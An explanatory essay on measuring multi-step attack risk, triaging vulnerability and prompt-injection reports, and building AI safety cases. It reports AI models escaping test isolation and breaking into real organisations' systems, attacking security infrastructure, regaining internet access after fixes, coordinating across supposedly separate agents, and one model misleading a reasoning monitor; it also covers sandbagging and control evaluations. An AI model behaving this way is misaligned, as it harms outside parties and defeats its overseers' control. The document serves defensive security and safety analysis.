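Barry Ezell and colleagues defended the formula, arguing that a probability always reflects what the analyst knows, whether the danger is a terrorist or a storm. Ezell also complained that nobody had shown the alternatives would work beyond toy examples. Brown and Cox (2011) replied in *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful* that one small counterexample can disprove a general claim. That is true, but it doesn't show that the alternatives are practical, since a defender using them still has to guess which routes and information the attacker has.

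The National Academies' *Review of the Department of Homeland Security's Approach to Risk Analysis* (2010) accepted that risk is "a function of" threat, vulnerability and consequence, which is a weaker claim than saying it equals their product. Similarly, listing the steps in an attack chain helps an evaluator see what has to go wrong, even when multiplying their rates would be a mistake.

### Report a product, a bound or no single number

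Multiplying the success rates of the steps gives a reasonable estimate for the whole chain if every rate comes from the same kind of attacker on the same system, and each later step was tested from states that the earlier steps produced. The splitting test of the email assistant meets these conditions. Its estimate is 3%, with a 95% interval of roughly 2% to 4.4%, or somewhat wider because many of the runs share a starting point. The evaluator should describe the 3% as the success rate of one attempt by this route. If some complete attacks gave a clearly different rate, the product is wrong and the evaluator should find out why.

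If the rates come from separate tests and nobody knows how the steps are related, a range is safer than a single estimate. As long as each step was at least as easy for the attacker in its test as it would be in the full chain, the chain's success rate can't exceed the lowest rate for any step. For example, if retrieval succeeds 20% of the time, obedience 30% and leakage 50%, the whole chain could succeed anywhere from 0% to 20% of the time.

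Dependence between steps can greatly weaken a bound on the whole chain's success rate. If the steps in the Gemini task are independent, forty failures in forty runs imply, at 97.5% confidence, that a complete trial succeeds at most about once in 16,600 attempts. If the steps can depend on one another in any way, the same failures support an upper limit of only about 9%, which is no better than the limit from forty failed attempts at the whole task. An evaluator who reports the first figure needs a good argument for independence.

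Parulekar and Liu suggest that auditors of catastrophic risks may prefer a method that tends to overestimate, because an underestimate is the worse error when someone has to accept such a risk.

No single number is appropriate if the attacker can choose among untested routes, wait for a better moment or change tactics after each failure, or if the handover state was mostly guesswork. In these cases, the evaluator can report the conditional rates with the conditions of each test, and give separate results for a few kinds of attacker. For the email assistant, these could be 3% for someone who sends one ordinary email and up to 98% for someone who sends 25 tuned ones. An average of the two would depend on how common each kind of attacker is, which none of the tests measured.

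## Decide whether a reported weakness needs a working exploit

Companies rarely have measured rates for a whole attack chain when they first hear of a weakness. They have a report from an outsider, often covering a single step. In a process called triage, security staff decide whether to fix the flaw, how severe to rate it and whether to pay the finder. These decisions need different amounts of proof. A company may fix a flaw based on a plausible argument but still want a demonstration before paying the finder.

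### Four questions before asking for an exploit

It makes sense to begin with the questions that are cheapest to answer.

1. Does the flaw cross a security boundary? If the attacker gains no power they lacked before, as in Chen's airtight-hatchway reports, a working exploit won't change the answer, so there is no reason to ask for one.
2. What must already be true? The attacker may need a stolen password, an unusual setting or a victim who clicks on something. A flaw in code that no attacker can reach usually drops out here.
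3. Do known partners complete the chain? A partner is another flaw, or an ordinary feature, that supplies a missing step. The email assistant's freedom to write to any address is harmless until something makes the assistant obey an outsider, but planted text is known to do that.
4. What does the fix cost, compared with the proof?

The last comparison can be written as a formula. Let F be the cost of the fix, C the cost of finding out whether the flaw is exploitable, q the probability that it is, and D the harm that the delay would do if it is. Fixing at once costs F. Waiting for proof costs C + q(F + D) on average, because the company pays for the fix and suffers from the delay only if the flaw is real. Fixing at once is therefore cheaper when

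(1 − q)F < C + qD

Suppose 15% of such weaknesses turn out to be exploitable and the proof would take ten hours. A four-hour fix is worth making immediately, even if delay would do no harm, because the expected wasted work is 0.85 × 4 = 3.4 hours, less than the proof would take. A 200-hour redesign should wait for proof, unless delaying the fix for an exploitable weakness would do harm equivalent to more than about 1,070 hours of work.

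The formula doesn't account for who produces the proof. If the finder has to build the exploit, C is close to zero for the company, so waiting looks attractive. But the finder may take months or give up, and D grows in the meantime. The third question also has a limitation, because attackers may know of partners that the company doesn't.

### How CVSS scores a chain

Many companies rank reports with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which is designed to rate single flaws from 0 to 10. It has no separate metric for chains, but the *CVSS v4.0 User Guide* (2023) from FIRST, the association of security teams that maintains the system, includes guidance for scoring them. The analyst scores each flaw separately, then scores the chain as one flaw, combining the way in from the first flaw with the damage from the last.

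Two invented flaws in a file server show the effect. Flaw A lets anyone on the internet get in as a guest, who can read a few unimportant files. Flaw B lets anyone with a basic login on the machine read every file on it. The arithmetic is easiest to follow in CVSS version 3.1, which many databases still use. For flaws like these, its base score is the sum of the exploitability and impact parts, rounded up to one decimal place.

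| | Exploitability | Impact | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flaw A | 3.89 | 1.41 | 5.3 (Medium) |
| Flaw B | 1.83 | 3.60 | 5.5 (Medium) |
| A, then B | 3.89 | 3.60 | 7.5 (High) |

A company that hurries only for flaws rated High would leave both open, and a stranger could read everything on the server.

The 7.5 is right only if flaw A provides what flaw B requires. If the guest is confined to a part of the server where flaw B doesn't work, there is no chain. The triager can check this without a polished exploit for either flaw by getting in as the guest and seeing whether that access is enough to start exploiting flaw B.

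CVSS also separates proof from severity. Version 4.0 lets an analyst lower a score when there is no known exploit or attack. If the analyst leaves the entry for exploit status blank, the score defaults to the worst case, in which attackers are already using the flaw.

### What Mozilla, Google and Apple ask for

Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, asks for the least proof when it rates its own bugs. Many serious browser flaws involve memory corruption, in which a program writes to memory it shouldn't touch. Mozilla often groups several such bugs in one advisory and presumes that, with enough effort, someone could have exploited some of them. This saves the weeks it would take to build exploits for bugs that developers will fix anyway. But nobody learns which of the bugs were dangerous, so the advisories are poor evidence of how often memory corruption leads to a real attack.

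Google pays outsiders who report a single step of an attack on Chrome, and pays more for fuller reports. The table gives the maximum reward for memory corruption at two places in Chrome, according to Google's *Chrome Vulnerability Reward Program Rules* as of March 2025. The amounts have changed since then.

| What the report showed | Outside the sandbox | In a renderer |
|---|---|---|
| An attacker can trigger the corruption | $25,000 | $7,000 |
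| The same, in a high-quality report | $35,000 | $10,000 |
| The attacker controls what the program writes, and where | $90,000 | $50,000 |
| The attacker's code runs | $250,000 | $55,000 |

In a renderer, the last step after a controlled write added only $5,000, so Google gave almost full credit for the write alone. Outside the sandbox, the same step added $160,000. For the higher amounts, Google let finders assume the renderer was already compromised, and it added the renderer reward if they had compromised it themselves.

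Under the rules, rewards also depended on preconditions. A sandbox escape that needed a long series of user actions earned between $1,000 and $2,000. Google paid nothing for bugs behind MiraclePtr, a protection against one common kind of memory error, because it no longer considered them security issues. But it offered $100,115 for a way around MiraclePtr. This is a reasonable way to rely on a barrier because it encourages people to look for evidence that the barrier fails.

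Apple puts more weight on complete chains. In October 2025, it doubled its top reward to $2 million for chains comparable to the spyware that companies sell to governments, and raised the maximum for an attack needing one click from $250,000 to $1 million. It explained that the only system-level iPhone attacks it had seen in real use came from such spyware, and that these attacks typically chain many flaws. Single components still earn smaller rewards. For a network attack that needs no action by the user, Apple pays up to $2 million if the finder reaches the kernel and up to $350,000 if the attack stops in user space, where ordinary programs run.

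By paying more for whole chains, Apple learns whether its defences hold up together, which separate bugs can't show. But a finder may keep quiet about the first flaw while working on the rest. Apple tries to prevent this by letting finders claim a reward for part of a chain immediately and submit the whole chain later for a larger reward. They must submit the whole chain before Apple releases the fix, and Apple resolves most reports within 90 days, so someone who expects to need six months still has a reason to delay reporting the first flaw.

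The October 2025 revision also introduced Target Flags, markers built into Apple's operating systems that a finder captures by reaching a certain level of control. One flag might show that the finder can read and write arbitrary memory, and another might show that they can run code. The flags serve the same purpose as the hidden random numbers in ExploitBench. Apple can check a flag automatically and pay before it fixes the flaw. The finder must also submit a demonstration of how they reached the flag, so guessing it doesn't count.

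### Machine-written reports

AI has made it very easy to write a report that sounds convincing, so proof matters more. The open-source project curl, whose software transfers data for a huge number of programs and devices, ended its bug bounty at the end of January 2026. AI-generated reports of nonexistent flaws were taking up too much of its maintainers' time, and the maintainers hoped fewer people would send such reports without a reward.

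By April 2026, curl's problem had shifted from worthless reports to the number of reports, according to *High-Quality Chaos*, a post on the project's experience. About 15% to 16% of reports described confirmed vulnerabilities, a share at or above that of 2024, and many more identified ordinary bugs. Reports were arriving at about twice the rate of 2025, which was already more than double that of earlier years. Ending the bounty may have improved report quality, but AI models were also improving at the time, so curl's figures can't show which mattered more.

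Google has had less success. *Google praised AI for finding bugs* (Keverenge, 2026) reports that in March Google tightened the rules of its bounty for open-source software, asking for stronger proof of some flaws. Some reports had contained invented explanations of how an attacker could trigger a bug, and others had described real mistakes in code that could never run. On 1 October Google stopped accepting reports of product vulnerabilities in that programme because of a sharp rise in automated submissions, most of them invalid. It plans to give an update in early 2027.

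Requiring proof doesn't help much if people still have to check it by hand. Target Flags work better when there are many reports, because a finder who has captured one has already done most of the triage. Apple rejects AI-discovered issues that nobody has validated, and if someone keeps sending them, it may stop processing that person's reports for 180 days. During that time, it will still process a report if the finder has captured the right flag.

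Google changed Chrome's bug bounty rewards twice in 2026. SecurityWeek's *Google Adjusts Bug Bounties* reported that in the spring, Google cut the base reward for memory-safety flaws to $500, with multipliers for how easily an attacker could reach and exploit the flaw. After a surge in AI-driven submissions, it also began to phase out its bonuses for demonstrating control of memory or code execution. Google now wanted short reports with something that reproduced the bug, since its own tools could produce the long explanations.

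Gangwar (2026), in *Google will pay you up to $20,000 for Chrome security bugs*, reported a partial reversal in October. The base reward rose to $2,000, and a controlled write could now earn up to $20,000. Google also set a flat $5,000 reward for flaws in the V8 sandbox, Chrome's inner barrier. In the spring, the maximum for a full chain had stayed at $250,000, 500 times the base reward at the time. That sum is 125 times the new base. The October rates look better balanced for a company that wants reports of single steps, because a finder with half a chain now has more reason to report it.

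### When the missing steps take six days

AI has also made it riskier to leave a partial attack chain unfixed. *Zero to Calc in Six Days* (Dolan-Gavitt, 2026) describes a Chrome exploit that the security firm XBOW built that August. It ran code on a Windows computer when the user opened a web page. XBOW's researchers directed AI agents running the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol and spent about $40,000 on AI usage. Dolan-Gavitt estimates that, before language models, a chain like this would have taken a four-person team six to nine months.

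The six days followed a long period of preparation. The Hacker News' *Researchers Used a Public OpenAI Model to Build a $250,000 Chrome Full-Chain* (2026) reports that XBOW had set itself the challenge in January and that its first full chain took two months. People chose the targets, questioned the agents' results and decided which parts to join. The result is therefore evidence of what an experienced team can do, but much weaker evidence of what a beginner could do with the same model.

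XBOW's exploit still matters for triage, mainly because of how the team organised the work. They built it from interchangeable parts and kept spares. When they learned that Google already knew about one of the bugs, they replaced that part and the chain still worked. Even if a triager knows of no other bug that would complete a chain with the reported flaw, a team like this can supply one within days.

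Google paid XBOW $250,000 and fixed all three bugs. It had given a High severity rating to the two that have public identifiers. The last listed fix came out on 3 September, 27 days after XBOW finished. That is well within Chromium's 60-day target for High-severity flaws, but more than four times as long as the chain took to build.

Anthropic's *Discovering and exploiting vulnerabilities in critical, real-world software with Claude* (2026) also describes five attack chains that an unreleased model built over a few months. One ran code in Chrome after a single click, another ran code on Linux with no action by the user, and a third got past Android's lock screen.

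Faster chain-building raises D, the harm from delay, which favours fixing at once. The same models also lower C, since a vendor can have one try to build the exploit. Both changes make it harder to justify leaving a plausible report in a queue until its finder proves more. The models can also lower F. In July 2026, Google's *Stronger with every update* described using AI to find and fix hundreds of Chrome bugs faster than before. But a fix still has to reach users, and Chrome applies an update only when the browser restarts.

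### Reports of prompt injection

Triage is harder for AI products because the security boundary is less clear. A finder can often show that a model followed planted instructions, but the vendor can often reply that models sometimes do that. *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns* (Poireault, 2026) reports a talk by Ariel Fogel, a contributor to the software-security organisation OWASP. Fogel explained that a language model reads its instructions, the user's request and any retrieved text as a single sequence, with no reliable way to give one part more authority than another. On that view, a vendor can't rely on the model to ignore planted instructions and has to base the security boundary on what the model can do.

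Vendors' bounty rules have moved in this direction. Google's bounty for AI products, opened in October 2025, left out jailbreaks, which get a model to produce content it should refuse, but accepted planted text that made a product leak a victim's data or change something in the victim's account. Microsoft's severity scale for AI flaws puts an injection in its top class if it takes another user's data without any action by the user, and in a lower class if the user has to click. In March 2026 OpenAI began accepting injections that hijack a user's agent and cause harm, provided they work at least half the time.

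These rules require a harmful outcome, so triagers don't have to pay for every odd response. OpenAI's success threshold also makes reports easier to reproduce, but it is a poor measure of how dangerous an attack is. An attack that works 10% of the time has about a 93% chance of succeeding at least once in 25 independent attempts. A vendor could reasonably decline to pay for a report of such an attack, but should still want to receive it.

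When a report shows only that an agent obeys planted text, a triager can check the agent for what the developer Simon Willison calls the lethal trifecta: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate with the outside. An agent with all three already has the other parts of the chain that an attacker needs. The email assistant has them, because it reads the employee's mail, reads mail from strangers and can send messages. Its owner should therefore accept a report that shows only that planted text can steer it. The easiest fix will often be to remove one of the three, for instance by limiting whom the assistant can write to.

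Meta has turned the idea into a rule that an agent should have no more than two of these properties in any session that runs without human approval. Fogel considers both the idea and the rule helpful but incomplete, since researchers have shown attacks that work with only two properties. A triager therefore shouldn't reject a report just because one property is missing.

### The Cursor dispute

A working exploit doesn't always resolve disagreement about a reported weakness, as a dispute over the AI coding tool Cursor shows. *Cursor 0day*, published in July 2026 by Mindgard, a firm that sells security tests of AI systems, describes a flaw in the Windows version. When a developer opened a project, Cursor searched for a program it needed in several places, including the project's own folder. If an attacker had put a malicious file there with the same name, Cursor ran it without asking. Mindgard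 demonstrated this safely with a renamed copy of the Windows calculator, which opened repeatedly while the project was open.

Mindgard says it reported the flaw on 15 December 2025 and had trouble getting a reply. Cursor's head of security eventually acknowledged that a fault in an automated process had kept the report out of the usual channel, and invited Mindgard to resubmit it through HackerOne, a company that runs bug bounty programmes. The second report was closed as "Informative" and out of scope. After Mindgard objected, HackerOne reopened it, reproduced the flaw and passed the details to Cursor. By Mindgard's account, Cursor then stopped answering and released more than 70 new versions without fixing the flaw, so Mindgard published its findings.

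The closure is the closest thing in this account to a defence of Cursor's position, and there is an argument for it. Developers routinely run code from projects they download, so a vendor could argue that anyone who opens a stranger's project has chosen to trust it. If so, the attacker gains nothing new, and the report fails the first question however well the exploit works.

That argument is weak here. People also open projects to read them, often to decide whether to trust them, and Cursor gave no warning that opening one would run a program from it. The other three questions also favour a fix. The attacker needs only a Windows user who opens the project, developers routinely share projects, and stopping Cursor from looking in that folder would presumably be quick. Since HackerOne had already reproduced the flaw, asking for more proof would have gained Cursor nothing.

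Publication also told attackers about the flaw while users were still exposed. Mindgard advised companies to block the program by name in developers' project folders, and individuals to open unfamiliar projects only in an isolated environment. If Cursor treats opening a project as trusting it, it could say so in its published rules, as Chromium does for the parts of Chrome it doesn't try to defend. Finders would then know whether a flaw would qualify before they wrote a report, and users would know not to open a stranger's project just to look at it.

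## Use partial results in a safety case

The Cursor dispute was about one flaw, but a company that wants to switch on an email assistant has to argue that the whole system is safe enough to use despite flaws nobody has reported yet. A safety case is that argument in writing. Nobody can run every possible attack from start to finish, so much of the evidence comes from partial tests, and the author has to explain what each test assumed and what it left out.

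### How a safety case divides a risk

*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) is an early example of such a safety case. Its inability argument is meant to show that an AI model isn't capable enough to add much to the risk of cyberattacks, even without safeguards. The template breaks this claim down in stages.

1. The claim at the top is that releasing the model poses no unacceptable cyber risk.
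2. The author divides cyberattacks into conventional and novel ones.
3. The author turns conventional attacks into a list of risk models, each with an attacker, a method and a target. In one example, a technical person who is not a security expert uses the AI to find and exploit flaws in critical national infrastructure.
4. For each risk model, the author chooses proxy tasks, which are hacking puzzles similar enough to the real work to predict success at it.
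5. The evaluator tests whether the AI raises that person's performance to the level of a cybersecurity apprentice or higher.

A safety case can use partial tests when a puzzle stands in for a real attack. Its author must then defend a side-claim that the puzzle and the test conditions represent the real attack, and that side-claim should cover any steps the AI was given. Suppose a puzzle gives the AI a file known to contain a flaw. If the AI still fails, that is stronger evidence of inability than a failure in a complete attack, where it might only have missed the file.

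The template also includes defeaters, which are reasons the claim might be false despite the evidence. For example, an evaluator under commercial pressure might choose tasks the AI does badly on.

To keep the list of risk models manageable, Goemans and colleagues test at least the easiest ones. In its summary of the template, the UK AI Security Institute explains that a system that can't carry out the easiest harmful actions very likely can't carry out harder ones. That inference is reasonable if tasks that are hard for people are also hard for AI, but Astra solved a larger share of Irregular's Hard challenges than of its Medium ones, so an evaluator should probably test a few harder attacks too.

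Novel attacks are harder to handle because nobody can list them in advance. The template relies on monitoring after release, a procedure for revising the case, and an emergency plan for taking the AI offline. Goemans and colleagues point out that harm could spread faster than the monitors notice it, and that developers have strong reasons not to withdraw a product. A developer that has published the model's weights can't withdraw the model at all.

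Dividing attacks into conventional and novel ones covers every attack only by putting all the unknown routes into a category that nobody can test before release. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) sketches a similar inability argument and cautions that such a case might not be sufficient or sound, even for near-term systems.

### What each case takes for granted

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) also divides attacks into scenarios and steps, but adds numerical estimates. Its nine models cover attacks ranging from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states. Each model estimates yearly damage from the number of attackers, how often they attack, how often they succeed and how much harm each successful attack does. The steps come from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods, and the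 attacker must complete every step in the model.

In some models, Murray and colleagues set the success rate for research and preparation at 100%, because an attack can't begin until the attacker has finished preparing. They account for failed preparation by lowering the number of attempts per year, and for poor preparation by lowering the success rates of later steps. They sometimes set evading defences at 100% too, because the estimates for other steps already account for its difficulty. The models still include the difficulty of these steps, but quoting the success rate without the number of attempts leaves part of it out.

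The table compares these choices with those in the inability template and in OpenAI's tests of whether Astra stays within its permissions.

| Source | What it assumes | Why | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goemans and colleagues | No safeguards stand in the attacker's way | The claim is about skill alone | The result can't show what safeguards add |
| Goemans and colleagues | Failing the easiest attacks means failing harder ones | Harder attacks should need more skill | An AI may find a "hard" attack easier |
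| Murray and colleagues | The attacker has finished preparing | Failed preparation already lowers the number of attempts | The success rate is misleading by itself |
| Murray and colleagues | The attacker can use all of the AI's abilities | Attackers can get around safeguards or modify open models | The estimate is too high where safeguards work |
| OpenAI | Production safeguards don't intervene | The test measures the model's own conduct | The result can't show whether the safeguards would fail too |

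Most of these assumptions favour the attacker, so they are fairly safe in an argument that a system is secure. The assumption about harder attacks is riskier because it rules out a whole group of attacks without testing them.

### If the attacker lacks a skill

An inability argument needs evidence that every route to the harm includes a step the attacker can't complete. The tests also have to show the AI's best performance. For the most demanding cases, Goemans and colleagues want evaluators to keep improving the prompts, tools and extra training until more effort makes little difference. They also want evidence that the AI is not deliberately doing badly (sandbagging).

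Even a careful evaluator may lack resources that an attacker has, such as a government's private collection of software flaws. Goemans and colleagues therefore suggest setting the threshold low enough that a somewhat better result by a real attacker would not yet be dangerous.

Growing skill is the main threat to the argument that a model lacks the skill for an attack. When Rodriguez and colleagues tested Gemini 2.0 Flash in 2025, it solved one of 12 challenges rated hard. After designating Astra Critical in September 2026, OpenAI could no longer argue that its newest model lacked the skill.

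The argument can also fail even if the model doesn't change, because an attacker can get the missing step from another AI or a human specialist. An inability case should therefore name the exact model, tools and budget the evaluator tested, and set a date for repeating the test. An inability case would be a poor choice for the email assistant, because the company will probably upgrade the model.

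### If several imperfect barriers share the work

Once OpenAI could no longer argue that Astra was incapable of causing severe harm, its case for release depended on layers of safeguards. To guard against malicious people using Astra for an attack, OpenAI combined trained refusals with classifiers, later detection of abuse, and stricter limits for risky accounts. To guard against Astra taking harmful actions that nobody had authorised, it combined training with monitors that check Astra's reasoning and actions and can stop a task.

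To test the training, OpenAI gave models some of the hardest tasks from ExploitGym, the hacking test behind the Hugging Face incident, and watched whether they attacked the surrounding security infrastructure instead of solving the task. GPT-5.6 Sol attempted such attacks in 56% of tests and Astra in none. This result is good evidence that the training improved, but it can't show how often the monitors would catch Astra if the training failed.

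That matters because one fault can defeat several barriers at once, which is called a common-cause failure. Suppose the email assistant's outgoing filter and its log monitor each miss 5% of attacks. If their misses are independent, 0.25% of attacks will get past both. If four-fifths of each one's misses come from a shared blind spot, perhaps because both use the same AI model, about 4% will get past both, or 16 times as many.

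Anthropic found a shared weakness of this kind when it checked whether its safeguards would have caught three incidents in which Claude models broke into real systems during hacking tests. The classifiers on its public model Fable 5 would have blocked all three, and those in its coding product would have blocked two. Monitors that read a model's reasoning after the event would have caught two but missed the one involving Claude Mythos 5. Mythos had argued, against considerable evidence, that it was in a simulation, and that argument also misled the monitor about its harmful actions.

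An evaluator making this argument should run the same attacks past every barrier, with each barrier recording what it would have stopped but not intervening. The results will show which attacks get past all the barriers. The evaluator should also list what the barriers share, such as a supplier, an administrator's account or log storage, and let the test attacker target anything on the list.

The evidence can also share a weakness with the barriers. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, warn that an attack on the assurance infrastructure can be a path to harm. Someone who can alter the email assistant's logs could hide a leak and make the filter look reliable.

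### If one barrier carries the case

A simpler argument is that one barrier holds even if everything before it fails, which is what control evaluations try to show. The evidence comes from a determined attack on that barrier. However well the barrier did in the test, the argument fails if there is a route around it that the safety case didn't list.

AI companies rely on this argument when they measure hacking ability. They switch off a model's safeguards to see what it can do, and count on isolation from the internet to keep it away from real systems. In 2026, several companies found that the isolation had failed.

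Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported in July that models had broken into three organisations' systems. Anthropic had told the models they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration at Irregular, the firm running the tests, had left them connected. Neither Anthropic nor Irregular knew, and the two affected organisations that Anthropic had reached had not noticed anything either.

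OpenAI reported that its models had also reached the internet from an Irregular test that was supposed to be isolated, and Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* confirmed that access had been unintentionally available. In September, *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026) reported that Google's Gemini had broken into three companies during Irregular's tests in May. Irregular told Axios that the same security issues had led to the other companies' incidents, and that it had since fixed all known problems on its side. This was a common-cause failure. Several developers relied on the same test provider, so each developer's use of isolated tests was not independent evidence that isolation worked.

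OpenAI's Hugging Face incident was different because the models broke through existing controls. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) explains that an internal team saw signs of forbidden internet access in late May. The leaders who handled a related security incident in early July didn't know how significant the earlier activity was. OpenAI blocked a known weakness, rebuilt the affected service and resumed testing, but by 8 July the models had regained internet access. Closing the route the models had used was not enough to show that the barrier now held.

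### A closed step needs evidence too

A safety case should therefore include as much evidence for the claim that an attacker can't take a step as for the claim that an attacker can. Wrongly assuming the attacker can take a step usually makes the system look more dangerous than it is, but wrongly assuming the attacker can't may invalidate the whole argument.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) admits that the company had been "largely relying on a single layer of defense", the configuration of the test environment. Anthropic now asks its partners to verify that the environment is isolated before every evaluation, and wants them to have the tested model try to escape first, under close supervision and without internet access. Checking the settings guards against a connection left open by mistake, as happened at Irregular. The escape attempt is more relevant to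 OpenAI's incident, in which models defeated the controls.

Anthropic also asks testers to phrase limits as instructions. A prompt should tell the model not to use the internet rather than claim that there is no internet. If someone misconfigures the network, the instruction still makes sense, but the claim becomes false and gives the model a reason to treat real systems as part of the exercise.

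One instance of a model showing restraint is also too little evidence to treat a step as closed. In one of the incidents, an internal Anthropic model stopped its attack when it realised the target was real. In July, Anthropic cited this as a reason for cautious optimism. In September, after rerunning parts of the incident, Anthropic found that the model usually continued the attack and may have stopped the first time by luck.

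Even a search for past failures can miss some. Anthropic's first review covered 141,006 test runs but missed a set of transcripts from runs that also had internet access. Those transcripts contained a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as serious.

### A safety case for the email assistant

In this invented case, the company buys its assistant's AI model from a developer. A safety case for the model that customers could build on would be useful to the company, but Barrett and colleagues found that developers do not currently make these available. The company therefore assumes that the model will obey planted text, and relies on a barrier outside the model.

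- Claim: For the next six months, an outsider who can only send email to staff cannot make the assistant send a confidential document to an address the company has not approved.
- Granted steps: The attacker's email arrives, the search finds it, and the assistant does whatever the attacker wants with the functions it has.
- Barrier: The mail server lets the assistant write only to approved addresses. The assistant cannot change the list.
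- Routes treated as closed: The assistant cannot invite outsiders to meetings, share files by link or load anything from the web.
- Test: A tester who knew the rules replaced the model with a script and tried to get a dummy contract out. The tester also tried every closed route from the assistant's real account while recording its network traffic.
- Result: In the first round, a meeting invitation reached an outside address, although the settings page showed that feature as switched off. The company removed the assistant's access to the calendar and repeated the whole test. None of the 400 attempts in the second round got the dummy contract out.
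- Remaining doubts: The attempts cover only the tricks that one tester thought of. An attacker who takes over an approved supplier's mailbox could still receive the contract. A mail administrator can change both the approved list and the logs, so a single stolen account could defeat the barrier and hide the leak. The claim also does not cover an employee who forwards the contract after reading a false summary.
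- What voids the case: The company gives the assistant a new tool, permission or data source, changes the mail server's rules, replaces the model, or finds a document outside that it cannot explain. The case also lapses after six months.
- What happens then: The company switches off the assistant's ability to send mail until someone has reviewed the case and repeated the affected tests.

A new tool voids the safety case because it may provide a route around the mail server. A new data source may give attackers another place to plant text. For example, if the assistant starts reading a shared folder, anyone who can upload a file there can do so, and the claim about an outsider who can only send email no longer covers every attacker.

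A new model is included because it might be more skilled and find a route that the tester's script never tried. Greater obedience would make no difference, since the case already assumes complete obedience. The company can probably keep most of the case and let the new model try to get the dummy contract out.

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) argues more broadly that a safety case needs to consider a system's capabilities throughout its life, and criticises the literature for concentrating on deployment. The list of voiding events helps with this if someone is responsible for noticing them. The person who approves new tools for the assistant should also have to sign off on the safety case.

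### What splitting a risk can hide

Critics object that dividing a risk into parts hides how the parts affect one another. Goemans and colleagues concede that combined scores from separate tasks may not capture everything an AI can do in practice. Murray and colleagues ask experts for a single success rate for each type of step, even if the attacker repeats that step. They acknowledge that moving from one computer to another may be easier for an attacker who has already done it once. Their models also treat each step as either a complete success or a complete failure.

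In OpenAI's incident, AI agents that were supposed to work separately found a way to share discoveries and continue one another's work. Testing each agent by itself would have underestimated what they could do together.

Splitting a risk can also make an estimate look more precise than it is. The email assistant's 400 failed attempts would normally give 95% confidence that fewer than 0.75% of attempts succeed. But a fixed rule on a mail server doesn't fail at random, so the variety of the attempts matters more than their number.

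Goemans and colleagues avoid a numerical limit on acceptable risk because it would suggest a rigour that doesn't yet exist. Murray and colleagues do publish numbers, so that experts can see exactly where they disagree, but advise against basing decisions on the exact figures yet. Nine human experts' estimates for one of the models varied much more on quantities, such as the number of attackers, than on probabilities. AI models simulating experts gave lower estimates of total risk, with less uncertainty. A narrow range may therefore reflect who made the estimate more than how much anyone knows. For now, these numbers are more useful for deciding what to investigate than for judging whether a risk is acceptable.

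Defenders of partial tests can reply that an end-to-end test samples only a few routes. The three incidents in Anthropic's first review involved six of the 141,006 runs, so someone who read 1,000 random runs would have had about a 4% chance of seeing one of the six. Directly checking whether the test machines could reach the internet could have exposed the misconfiguration before any model ran. Anthropic's usual pre-release tests didn't cover the problem either, because none of them combined mixed signals about whether the setting was real with a task that had no permitted solution.

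The reply is a good argument for keeping partial tests, but it doesn't address the objection about interactions. A list of steps can also omit routes, as can a sample of complete attacks. A company can reduce both problems by reserving some testing time for complete attacks by someone who hasn't seen the list. If the email assistant's contract leaks through a route that isn't in the safety case, the company should correct the list of routes before it recalculates any success rates.
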